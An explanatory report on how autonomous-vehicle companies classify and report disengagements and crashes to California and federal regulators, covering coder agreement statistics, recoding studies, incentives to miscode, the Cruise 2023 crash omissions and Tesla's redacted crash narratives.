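The failure reports are broader than the old ones in one respect, because the form covers permits for selling or operating Level 3 cars, which may prompt the human to take over. Manufacturers of privately owned cars must report each failure but may omit when and where it happened.

The California DMV also gave itself more say over which systems the rules cover. To decide whether a car's features reach Level 3, it can now look beyond the company's own description and use any relevant information, including the company's demonstrations and reports from other agencies and the media. The new rules don't change the classification of Tesla's Full Self-Driving as driver assistance.

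After a system failure, the DMV can demand sensor data from the 30 seconds before it, including camera footage and the commands the car issued. This may be the strongest check in the rule, because it lets someone outside the company see what happened. For other incidents on public roads, the DMV can request information, but only if it knows about them. The rules on collisions require cars to store 30 seconds of sensor data and companies to keep it for three years, but the section on system failures has no matching requirement.

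The California DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that some provisions applied at once and others would follow in stages. Companies had to start reporting 120 days after the rules took effect. If the 120 days ran from the day of adoption, they ended on August 26, and the first reports were due in September or October 2026. The section on system failures requires companies to send these reports to the DMV but does not require anyone to publish them.

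### A driver brakes on a hunch

Suppose a test car is traveling at 40 miles per hour toward a delivery van parked at the curb. The test driver sees feet under the van and brakes in case someone steps out. Nobody does, and the car has logged no malfunction.

The company may have to report this takeover, depending on what its engineers find and which rule they apply.

| What the engineers find | Old rule | April 2025 draft | Adopted rule |
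|---|---|---|---|
| The car had seen the feet and was about to slow down | Depends on the meaning of "requires" | Report | Do not report |
| All parts worked, but the car would have braked too late | Report | Report | Depends on the meaning of "malfunction" |
| A camera was dropping images, which neither the car nor the driver had noticed | Report if safety required the takeover | Report | Depends on the meaning of "in response to" |

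The second row is the most important. The engineers could reasonably argue that nothing malfunctioned, because the software did what they had built it to do, and that the design needed improving. They could just as reasonably argue that a car that brakes too late for pedestrians cannot drive reliably, so its performance counts as "degraded." One of the nine codes is "software issue," but it is unclear whether that includes a bad decision by working software.

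In the third row, the system malfunctioned and the driver took over, but the driver braked because of the feet and didn't know about the camera. A strict reader could leave the event out on the grounds that the driver wasn't responding to the failure. That would be a strange result for a rule about the system's reliability, and the DMV would probably object if it learned of the omission.

The ban on excluding events by simulation does not settle these cases. It prevents a company from dropping a system failure because a replay ended without a crash, but it does not stop the company from using a replay to decide whether there was a failure in the first place. If the replay shows the car slowing down in good time, the company can conclude that the car was working properly and the driver was just being careful.

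Under the new rule, the company still has to judge whether a precautionary takeover counts. It used to decide whether safety had required the driver to act, and now it decides whether a malfunction came first. The new question is somewhat better because engineers can look for a malfunction in stored data, whereas what safety "required" may depend on what a pedestrian would have done. The draft avoided both questions by making the driver's decision to take over enough for the takeover to count, but this made the list much longer.

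### Braking, stuck cars and police notices

The other new reports depend less on the company's judgment. The California DMV rules define a hard-braking event as one in which the automated system brakes at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 meters per second, or nearly 7 miles per hour. Two engineers with the same speed data should get the same count, since neither has to judge whether the braking was necessary. The company also reports how the system classified the object it braked for. One option is "no recognized object", which could reveal cars that brake when nothing is there.

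The California DMV based the threshold on research into human drivers, citing work that included a 2021 analysis by Mao and colleagues. That analysis found that a threshold of 0.47g, just under 5 meters per second squared, was best at identifying problem drivers. People who often brake hard tend to have noticed hazards late. The same may not be true of a machine, which might brake hard because it has spotted a child sooner than a person would have.

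The California DMV limited the hard-braking reports to roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or more, partly because, it said, hard braking can be "responsive and appropriate behavior" and a high count could mislead the public. It also reasoned that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads. The limit excludes many of the residential streets where robotaxis meet pedestrians. The count would also miss the case of the driver who saw the feet under the van, because a person did the braking.

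For driverless cars, companies report *immobilizations*, in which a car gets stuck and someone has to intervene. The California DMV traced this measure to 2021 and 2022, when it began to hear of driverless cars stopped in the road, which the old rules did not require companies to report. Remote assistants resolve many of these stops by sending the car advice, and the department was interested in the ones where someone had to retrieve the car. The monthly report includes how long each stop lasted, how the car was moved, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks. Bystanders could confirm most of these facts. A company can still reduce its count by improving its remote assistance, which would help traffic but might not mean that the car drives any better.

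Police notices leave the first decision about an event to an officer instead of the company. Since July 2026, an officer who sees a self-driving car commit an apparent traffic violation can issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marked it for priority review. An officer who issues a notice without stopping the car also sends a copy directly to the DMV. The company cannot reclassify the event as a precaution before the DMV learns of it. The weakness of these notices is that they only cover violations an officer is there to see.

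### Taking Waymo off the freeways

In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, mainly citing specific incidents rather than counts. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, and a video of it spread widely. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

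*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order took effect on November 11 and covered Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman blamed "recurring incursions" into construction zones where people were working. *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that he told KQED the latest incursions came after earlier restrictions and corrective measures, which followed similar incidents on May 18. Potter notes that Waymo's June recall report to federal regulators had already listed over a dozen cases of its cars driving into work zones on closed stretches of freeway.

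Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. Many disengagements also caused none, and under the old rule a company might have used that as a reason to leave an event out. The DMV instead treated the repetition of the incidents as the danger. Its rules define an imminent hazard by the likelihood of severe injury, so it could act before one occurred.

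The monthly reports would have been a poor way to detect this problem. A system failure becomes reportable when a test driver takes over, and these cars had no test driver. A car that drives smoothly past a line of cones has not braked hard, and it has not been immobilized unless it gets stuck. A police notice could have covered the encounter with the Highway Patrol, but the DMV did not mention one in its published explanation. The news reports of the order cite none of the new monthly data.

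Waymo also paused its freeway service in other states but plans to keep testing on freeways with a "trained autonomous specialist" in the car, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Before the DMV lifts the restriction, Waymo has to show that it has fixed the problem. If a specialist takes the wheel as the car heads for a closed lane, Waymo will have to decide whether the car malfunctioned or the specialist was just being careful. The takeover would go in Waymo's monthly failure report only if the car malfunctioned.

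## Would two people give the same event the same code?

Two engineers who review the same takeover may disagree about whether the car malfunctioned. *Inter-rater agreement* measures how often people who code independently give the same event the same code. Two trained coders of accident causes typically disagree on nearly a third of items. Researchers who recoded California's disengagement reports rarely measured agreement, but their studies attribute widely different shares of disengagements to each cause.

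### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two people each sort the same 100 interventions into "failure" and "no failure".

| | Second coder: failure | Second coder: no failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: failure | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First coder: no failure | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 85 of the 100, but luck would produce much of that. The first coder says "failure" 20% of the time and the second 15%. If both handed out codes at random at those rates, they would both say "failure" for 3% of events (0.20 × 0.15) and both say "no failure" for 68% (0.80 × 0.85), so they would agree on 71%. *Cohen's kappa*, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures how much of the remaining 29 points the coders achieved:

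κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Whether 0.48 is acceptable depends on the scale. *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, 2013) uses two common ones. A value like this is "moderate" on one but unreliable on the other, which requires at least 0.67 and was designed for a closely related statistic.

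Raw agreement is most misleading when a category is rare. In the example, most of the 85% agreement comes from the 75 events that both coders dismissed. At least one coder called the other 25 events failures, and they agreed on only 10 of those. If each coder instead found ten failures among 1,000 interventions, with none in common, their raw agreement would be 98%, but kappa would be slightly below zero. Failures are usually the rare category, so a developer could truthfully report 98% agreement even if its coders never agreed that an event was a failure.

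Kappa can also be misleading when categories are rare. Ergai dropped it from one analysis because it was negative even where raw agreement was very high. The full table is therefore more useful than kappa or raw agreement alone.

### What researchers found in California's descriptions

Google's early disengagements are a rare case in which two research teams classified many of the same events. In *Analysis of Autopilot Disengagements Occurring During Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Lv, Cao and colleagues (2018) studied the first year of reports. They blamed software for over 80% of the failures that Google's cars had detected. They count perception, positioning, planning and control as software, so a car mistaking a branch for an obstacle would count as a software problem.

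In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues analyzed 5,328 disengagements from the first two rounds of reports. They compiled a dictionary of phrases from the descriptions, and a program gave each event the fault tag that shared the most keywords with it. They attributed 53% of Google's events to perception and only 36% to hardware and software combined. The samples differ because they included a second year and the drivers' own takeovers, but much of the gap comes from what each team meant by "software".

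The recoding may also have shifted blame. Banerjee and colleagues put 47 of Google's events, or 10%, under planning and control. Google had blamed 33 events on reckless road users and 14 on its own wrong predictions, which also add up to 47. If Banerjee and colleagues combined those two groups, they counted other people's recklessness as a fault of the car. That might be defensible, since a good driver anticipates reckless people, but it differs from Google's account of the same events.

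Later teams had more reports and had to decide which to leave out. Boggs, Arvin and Khattak started with about 160,000 disengagements from 2014 to 2018 and kept 5,731. They removed about 147,000 because two companies had described every human takeover as "operator takeover". Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, had three student workers label the causes in reports from 2014 to 2020. They left out Apple's and Uber's reports because they were repetitive, and any description under five words. That rule would exclude Volkswagen's "Planner not ready", which identifies the part at fault, but keep Waymo's vaguer "Disengage for a software discrepancy".

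In *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban (2025) classified 39,273 disengagements from 2018 to 2022 and gave operator takeovers a separate category. In *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) coded the reports for 2022 and 2023 by hand for the US Department of Transportation.

The table gives each team's results as percentages, with some categories merged. It omits unclassified events, and also problems with maps and positioning where a team counted them separately.

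| Study | Perception | Prediction, planning or control | Hardware, software or general system | Other road users and surroundings | Driver's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | 44 | 20 | 34 | No separate share | No category |
| Boggs and colleagues | 21 | 42 | 26 | 12 | Removed |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14 | 48 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Kohanpour and colleagues | 10 | 33 | 2 | 16 | 39 |
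| Khan and colleagues | 17 | 56 | 17 | 1 | No category |

The teams studied different years and companies, so these differences do not measure only disagreement between coders. Some of them do come from the codebooks, most clearly for precautionary takeovers. Khan and colleagues report that drivers initiated 86% of the disengagements in their data, in many cases out of caution. Yet none of their seven categories is for caution, so a nervous driver's takeover is coded under whatever fault the description mentions. Zhang and colleagues would have put some of the same takeovers in a category for the driver's discomfort.

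### One sentence, thousands of reports

The 14,778 reports that Khan and colleagues studied contained only 542 distinct descriptions, because companies had pasted the same sentences into many reports. The researchers read each distinct description once and applied its code to every report that used it, so a single judgment could determine the cause coded for hundreds of events or more.

The results depend heavily on whether one counts reports or distinct descriptions. In 2022, causes outside the driving system, such as another driver's illegal maneuver, made up 17.6% of the distinct descriptions but only 1.7% of the reports. Apple filed 73% of that year's reports, so its stock phrases largely determined each cause's share of the statewide reports.

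Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, also studied the 2023 reports and found that 1,926 of them contained much the same explanation, that a wrong prediction by the car had led to a poor motion plan. Khan and colleagues classified 1,980 reports from that year under prediction. These are probably almost the same reports. If so, a coder who classified them by the last step, the poor motion plan, rather than the first could have put the 1,926 under planning. Prediction's share of the year's reports with a known cause would then have fallen from 31% to under 1%, and planning's share would have risen from 8% to 38%.

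Boilerplate also inflates agreement. Two coders who interpret a repeated explanation the same way would agree on all 1,926 reports that use it, so it makes more sense to calculate kappa on distinct descriptions.

Khan and colleagues noticed that test drivers wrote the descriptions in response to prompts from their companies, and that the prompts changed between 2022 and 2023. Over the same period, prediction problems rose from 25% to 60% of Apple's reports, while planning problems fell from 32% to 8%. A change in Apple's software could explain this shift, but so could a new prompt.

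### Why careful coders disagree

Vague categories cause some of the disagreement. Ward used a program to sort 312 distinct descriptions into eight groups and then named the groups by hand. Three of the groups are "Complex Navigation Difficulties", "Specific Navigation Challenges" and "Varied Navigation and Control Issues", and a botched lane change could go in any of the three. Sharper definitions and worked examples would help coders agree.

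The vagueness of "malfunction" in California's new rule could matter far more. According to Khan and colleagues, Fu and colleagues studied more than 2,500 reports from 2021 and attributed 69% of disengagements to insufficiencies, such as a missed object or a wrongly predicted path, and 14% to faults in hardware, software or other systems. If "malfunction" covers only faults, most of these events would fall outside the new rule.

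Better definitions cannot supply facts that are missing from a report. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that California's data does not show the underlying cause of a failure, although someone with access to the test logs could work it out. Two coders may even agree perfectly on a description because it contains so little information. Zhang and colleagues reported quality scores above 0.9 for their student workers, but those scores are for picking out the words in a description that state a cause or an effect. They do not show that the company had identified the right cause.

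Coders can also disagree when the facts are complete and the categories are clear, because an event may have several true causes. Banerjee and colleagues describe a Waymo prototype approaching a junction in Mountain View as a pedestrian began to cross. The software planned to yield, but the car did not stop. The test driver took over as a precaution and braked, and a vehicle that had been changing lanes behind it rear-ended the car.

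A coder could defend at least three causes:

- **Other road user.** The vehicle behind hit a braking car, and Banerjee and colleagues say its driver was at fault in law. One of the two labels they quote from Waymo's records is for a "recklessly behaving road user".
- **Perception.** Banerjee and colleagues blame the car's perception system for not working out quickly enough how the scene was changing.
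- **Planning.** The car had decided to yield and was still moving, so its plan for stopping was inadequate. Waymo's other label, "incorrect behavior prediction", is close to this.

All three can be correct, since a change in any one of them might have prevented the collision. An insurer would care most about the other driver, while the perception and planning engineers would each want to know about their own part. More evidence might show how much each cause contributed, but all three would still be causes. A codebook can let coders enter every cause that applies, as California's new form does. If coders must also pick a main cause, the codebook needs a rule for choosing one, such as picking the earliest error in the chain.

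### How well trained coders agree

Accident investigators have studied this problem more directly. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) sorts the human causes of accidents into 19 categories across four tiers, from unsafe acts to organizational influences. Ergai asked 125 people with similar training to code 95 causes from real accident and incident reports.

| Level of detail | Average agreement between coders | Kappa |
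|---|---|---|
| Four tiers | 84.8% | 0.79 |
| 19 categories | 68.7% | 0.67 |

Kappa for individual categories ranged from 0.46 for decision errors to 0.82 for causes such as the physical environment. The coders put one statement into ten different categories. Forty percent coded it as a decision error by the person doing the job, and 22% as a supervisory violation by the boss.

When 59 of the coders repeated the exercise two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers for decision errors only 63% of the time. The task was easier than a real investigation because the researchers had already picked out the causes and the coders only had to label them.

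Researchers disagree about whether this makes HFACS reliable. *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016), the journal version of the study, concluded that it was. *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell) reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable agreement. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected that the review had misrepresented three of them. Those studies tested a military version with about 150 extra subcodes. As with the rare categories discussed earlier, their high overall agreement came largely from coders rejecting subcodes that plainly did not apply. Burnham added that the Air Force had stopped coding its less serious ground accidents because the results were unreliable.

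Shappell, who co-wrote both the review and the 2016 study, replied that the Air Force should have cut the subcodes instead of abandoning the system. Ergai's results give him some support, since coders agreed much more on the four tiers than on the 19 categories. But other studies have found disagreement even with the standard categories. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* tested air traffic controllers and human factors specialists in a small military organization and found low consensus in both groups. *Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery*, by Cohen, Wiegmann and colleagues, reported better agreement among three trained analysts who coded observations from heart surgery, with kappas of about 0.64.

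### Language models as coders

Khan and colleagues tested whether a language model, which can apply one codebook to thousands of reports, would assign the same codes they had. For each description from 2023, their software retrieved the most similar descriptions from 2022 and put them in the prompt as examples, along with the codes people had given them. Google's Gemini Pro matched the human code for about 95% of reports but only 74% to 78% of distinct descriptions. Phi-2, a much smaller model, matched it for 79% of reports and 60% of distinct descriptions in its best setup.

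The lower figures better indicate how a model would classify an unfamiliar event, because much of Gemini's 95% came from recognizing boilerplate. Both models sometimes chose "other road users" or "control" where the researchers had chosen planning or prediction. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the human coders may have been inconsistent, or that the categories may overlap too much. They did not report how often two people agreed on the same descriptions, so it is hard to tell whether a person would do better than 78%.

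Today's models are far more capable and would probably score higher, but they would still lack facts that the companies left out. Automated preparation of the text can remove more facts. In one of Ward's examples, a description ends with "Non-inclement weather, dry roads", and the program dropped "non-inclement" but kept "weather". "Weather" was among the most common words in one of the groups, which Ward named "Adverse Condition System Failures". Khan and colleagues read descriptions from the same year by hand and found none that clearly gave weather as a cause.

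High agreement between two runs of the same model would be weak evidence that the codes are correct, since both runs may make the same mistake. The same caution applies when a developer's model codes why users interrupted it.

### When a changed code is suspicious

Because honest coders disagree this often, a changed code alone is not evidence of bad faith. A developer who moves an event from "failure" to "precaution" may have reread the log and changed their mind. Ergai's coders did so after two weeks, though they had nothing to gain from the change.

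The direction of the changes is more informative. In the example of 100 interventions, the coders disagreed about 15 events. The first coder was stricter in ten cases and the second in five. If each coder were equally likely to be the stricter one in each case, a split at least that uneven would happen about 30% of the time, but all 15 would go the same way only about once in 16,000 times. Even if they did, the cause might be a stricter coder or a new codebook that the developer adopted for good reasons. In blinded recoding, people code events again without knowing the first code or whose interests it serves, as a panel did for suicidal events in drug trials. This can remove the motive to favor one side, but it does not make a vague category clearer.

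Low agreement also means a developer could lower its published failure rate by choosing a different coder. The first coder found 20 failures and the second found 15, so replacing the first with the second would cut the rate by a quarter, even if both assigned only codes they thought were right.

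## What does a developer gain or lose by changing a code?

When careful coders can defend two codes for the same event, a company can choose the one that suits it without writing anything false. A lower failure count can help it with permits, press coverage, investors and lawsuits. But its engineers need to know the true causes of failures to fix the product, and a company that files a false report can be fined and lose its regulators' trust. The best-documented case is Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company, which left the worst part of a 2023 crash out of its reports to the US government.

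### What a better record is worth

Regulators decide whether a self-driving company may operate and expand. On the morning after the crash, the director of the California DMV was due at Cruise's offices to discuss a larger fleet in San Francisco, according to an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with the state. Anything that made the crash look less serious that day could have helped Cruise expand.

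Small differences in the number of recorded disengagements can change press rankings. Claims Journal reported that in California's figures for 2019, Waymo averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement and Cruise 12,221. Cruise would have ranked above Waymo if it had recorded about 8% fewer disengagements. Both companies criticized the measure even though it put them near the top. Jim McPherson, a transportation lawyer, told Claims Journal that some of the industry's objections were valid but that others seemed "disingenuous" because companies were not adequately explaining each disengagement.

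Before filing any reports, Apple argued in a 2017 letter to the DMV that companies' inconsistent reporting could lead to media stories that confused the public, according to MacRumors' *Apple Asks California DMV to Make Changes to Autonomous Vehicle Testing Policies*. It wanted to count only unexpected events or failures that required the driver to take control "in order to prevent a crash or traffic violation". Under its proposal, companies would have left out planned tests, the ends of tests, software errors that did not affect safety, takeovers in places where drivers were instructed to take over, such as construction zones, and any takeover at the driver's discretion.

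Apple's example of a discretionary takeover was a driver who thinks another vehicle is approaching too quickly. To tell whether such a takeover had prevented a crash, a company would have needed something like Waymo's replays. Yet Apple also asked the DMV to drop a proposed requirement to describe the incident that a takeover had avoided, saying this meant "speculation about future events that have not occurred". Under Apple's own definition, companies would have had to speculate in the same way, but in private. Apple was right that uneven reporting misleads readers, but its proposal would have made the reports more alike mainly by making them shorter. In 2018 it adopted much the same definition for its own figures.

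There is less evidence about investors and customers. Claims Journal noted that some analysts valued Waymo at more than $100 billion when disengagement reports were the only standardized public measure of the technology, but it did not show that the reports had affected any valuation. Consumer Watchdog used Nuro's figures to argue against Uber's planned robotaxis. This put pressure on Uber, a Nuro customer, but is not evidence of a lost sale.

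A cause code can look like an admission in a lawsuit. The woman injured in the Cruise crash received an $8 million settlement, according to SFist (2024), and a company facing a claim of that size has a reason to prefer codes that name a human as the cause. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that one of Tesla's crash reports for its automated cars carries the classification "remote operator collision". The label may be accurate, but it also moves attention from the software to an employee.

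Staff bonuses and release deadlines could give individual managers a reason to choose lenient codes. There seems to be no published case of a bonus or deadline changing a code at a self-driving company, although American air traffic control managers have misclassified errors made at their own facility. Companies tie growth to internal safety figures. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Consent Order*, the federal car safety regulator's 2024 settlement with Cruise, required the company to disclose the benchmarks it had to meet before expanding. A manager who would miss such a benchmark with one more failure will judge a doubtful event differently from a manager with nothing at stake.

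### Fewer takeovers, more danger

A company that sets a target for fewer interventions may meet it without making its system safer. Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving team and later ran Aurora, another self-driving company, told Claims Journal that using disengagement rate as a measure creates an "odd incentive", because test drivers feel pressure when deciding whether to intervene.

In a hypothetical month, test drivers are unsure 1,000 times whether the car will cope. Without a takeover, it would cope in 990 of these cases and hit something in the other ten, but the drivers cannot tell which are which. When told to take over whenever they feel unsure, they do so in 900 cases, including nine of the dangerous ones, and one collision happens. After the company sets its target, the drivers wait for clearer signs of trouble and take over in only 200 cases, including seven of the dangerous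 ones. Takeovers fall by 78%, and collisions rise from one to three.

A developer can also lower its published rate without changing any codes, by driving on easier roads. If a car needs one takeover per 1,000 miles on freeways and ten on city streets, a company that moves from an even split to 90% freeway driving will cut its overall rate from 5.5 to 1.9. Fenwick (2020), a law firm, reports that some people in the industry have accused rivals of making their figures look better this way, but it does not name the rivals.

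### The Cruise crash

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a Nissan hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked, ran her over and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7 miles per hour.

Early news stories blamed the Cruise car and did not mention the Nissan. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated for Cruise and General Motors, found that executives became fixated on correcting this mistake. One of them wrote about releasing an "exonerating video". At 3:45 a.m. Cruise's director of systems integrity told colleagues in the incident channel that the car had moved again after the impact. More than 100 employees had information about the dragging before Cruise briefed regulators that day.

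| Agency | What Cruise first told it | When it learned the rest |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A spoken summary without the dragging, a video that failed before that point, and a written report without it | From the full video later that day; in writing on November 3 |
| California DMV | A spoken account without the dragging, and a video whose content the two sides dispute | Later, from another government agency |
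| California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services | By phone, that the car stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance | From the full video on October 19 |

NHTSA's form asked for a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal drafted Cruise's first report, which was due within a day, and later told investigators he had not known that the car dragged the pedestrian. The deputy general counsel and the communications director had to approve his draft. The revisions changed "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her, but nobody discussed adding the dragging. Some employees later explained that they had understood the form to cover only the collision, so in effect they applied a narrower reporting threshold than the written one.

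The second report, due after ten days, was wrong because of a more ordinary mistake. Cruise let the paralegal decide alone whether anything had changed. He asked colleagues for updates on the incident and on the woman's condition. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning her condition, but the paralegal took it as an answer to both questions. He then told NHTSA in the report that there were no updates. Cruise did not describe the dragging in writing until November 3, after General Motors pressed it to do so.

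Cruise gave the state even less detail in writing. California's collision form for self-driving cars includes a narrative, but Cruise concluded that the form applied only to cars on a testing permit, and this car was in commercial service under a deployment permit. Cruise instead filed an insurance form with no narrative. That morning, an executive also emailed the DMV's director a summary of the crash that left out the dragging.

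The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. In June 2024 the Public Utilities Commission fined the company $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) described as the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise had withheld information. Cruise had first offered $75,000. In September NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty, and in November Cruise accepted a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks the terms.

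Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude. *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, by the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024), points out that the firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors. Smith also thought the firm had been too gentle about Cruise's decision not to correct what it had told the press. Ten months later Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge that did include intent. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California) describes the offense as providing a false record in order to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. That admission should carry more weight than the earlier finding, although companies also accept such agreements to avoid a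 trial.

State law was easier to violate. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) explained that a company that omits essential facts can break the rule against misleading the commission, whether or not the company intended to mislead.

### Omission and miscoding

The case against Cruise was about omission rather than miscoding. A company miscodes when it puts known facts under the wrong heading, such as recording a software fault as bad weather. Cruise reported the crash on time and as a crash, but its narrative left out what happened afterward.

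Readers can challenge a miscoded event if they have the facts. They could not have challenged Cruise's first report from its text alone, because it omitted that the automated car, after stopping, failed to notice a person underneath it and drove on. Two trained coders reading the report would probably have agreed that another driver caused the crash and that the car responded by stopping. With the full story, they would also have had to code the car's failure as a second event. The omission therefore kept a system failure out of the record without anyone choosing a false code.

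Omissions are also easier to prove than dishonest coding. NHTSA found this one by comparing the video with the report. To prove that a company miscoded an event dishonestly, a regulator would usually need evidence of why the coder chose the code, such as internal messages.

As part of its settlement, Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports to NHTSA and amended four more, all for low-speed crashes without severe injuries. The amendments added details about what the automated system had done. A company worried about blame would be tempted to leave out such details, but the review was looking for missing details about the system, so it was unlikely to find anything else.

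### What honesty saves

The three fines came to about $2.1 million, much less than the settlement with the injured woman. Cruise lost far more in other ways. It stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, according to Chapman (2024) in *NHTSA*. Its chief executive and chief product officer resigned, and it laid off 900 people, about a quarter of its staff, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). The crash alone would have caused some of this. But the DMV complained partly that Cruise had hidden the dragging, and a company that had disclosed it unprompted might have kept more of the regulators' goodwill.

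Penalties for false reports have since grown. NHTSA can now seek up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. These penalties should deter a company from leaving out a fact it knows, but they do less to stop it from choosing the more convenient of two defensible codes, because neither is plainly false.

Engineers need to know true causes, so a company has good reason to keep its internal codes accurate. This gives the public only limited protection, because the company can still give outsiders something vaguer. Cruise's staff knew before sunrise that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian, but the report Cruise sent to NHTSA that afternoon left this out.

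### Crash reports with the story removed

Companies can also give the regulator a full account and ask it to withhold parts from the public. NHTSA publishes data from the crash reports it collects. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025, lets a company claim that three fields contain confidential business information: the version of the automated system, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. The company must bracket the passages it wants withheld and submit a justification, which NHTSA can reject.

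Tesla has withheld the narrative in 99.9% of its reports on crashes involving driver assistance, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. Those reports cover nearly 4,000 crashes, about 85% of the industry's total. Lambert attributes this partly to how many miles Tesla's customers drive with the system on, so that share does not show that the cars are worse. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their narratives, which makes it hard to believe that a plain account of a crash is usually a trade secret. Tesla does release some narratives. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces the summary of a September 2026 report, in which an automated Tesla in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour.

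Without the narrative, outsiders often cannot assign a cause. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two crashes in which Teslas with driver assistance engaged had stopped in live traffic lanes. Tesla redacted the reasons. The system or the drivers might have stopped the cars, or something might have broken, and each cause would need a different code.

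Readers need the narrative to interpret even the word "engaged". NHTSA's order applies it to any use of the system in the 30 seconds before the crash, and even to a failed attempt to switch it on. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* that, after a Tesla crossed a highway median and killed a man, the company listed driver assistance as engaged in its data and withheld the details. Readers cannot tell from that entry alone whether the system was steering when the car left its lane or the driver had already taken over.

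Some secrecy may be justified, since a narrative can mention proprietary technology. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, filed in response to NHTSA's 2026 proposal to extend the order for three years, accepted that some technical details deserve protection but argued that the details of a crash on a public road rarely do. Companies can also redact too much. Smith noticed that the number of exterior views the car's cameras could capture was blacked out in the published technical analysis of the Cruise crash.

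Consumer Reports also objected to a reporting threshold that rewards companies for not knowing about crashes. A company has to report a crash only once it receives notice of it, so a company that looks harder for crashes will have more to report. Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system from a social media post two weeks later, and of another when federal investigators called after a month. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed that program to transmit crash data.

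### How reclassification would look in the data

Outsiders can look for four patterns in published figures. Each has an innocent explanation and a check that could help show whether that explanation is correct.

| Pattern | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| One category falls as a neighboring one rises | Engineers fixed one fault, and another became more common | Have people recode a mixture of old and new events with the dates hidden |
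| A figure jumps on the date of a codebook change | The new codebook is clearer, or a regulator required it | Code the same events under both codebooks |
| "Other" keeps growing | The system is meeting situations the codebook did not foresee | Read a random sample of "other" and count how many fit an existing code |
| Events bunch just below a reporting threshold | People round their estimates, or engineers designed the system to stay under the limit | Compare the reported values with original measurements |

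In Apple's reports, prediction problems rose from 2022 to 2023 while planning problems fell. Apple described the problems in stock phrases that lacked the detail needed for recoding to help explain the shift.

When the 2025 order took effect, NHTSA stopped sorting crashes in its charts by the system a car was equipped with and began sorting them by the system in use before the crash. The agency explains the change on its data page, so readers know not to treat a jump at that point as a change in safety.

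A growing "other" category is more worrying when the narratives are missing. NHTSA's form lets a company answer "Unknown, see Narrative" when asked which type of system was engaged, and the agency leaves those reports out of the chart. If the company also withholds the narrative, the public has no other way to learn which type it was.

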